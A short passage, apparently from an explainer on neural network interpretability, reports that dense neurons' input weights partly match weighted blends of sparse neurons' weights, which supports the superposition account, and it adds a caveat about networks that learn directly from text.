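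The dense neurons' input weights reflected these mixtures. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the input weights of the associated sparse neurons, counting stronger associations more. This average typically had a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the associations. This suggests a dense neuron's input weights are partly a blend of simpler neurons' input weights, as the superposition account predicts. But the dense layer learned only to copy a sparse one, so a network that learns directly from text may mix its features differently.
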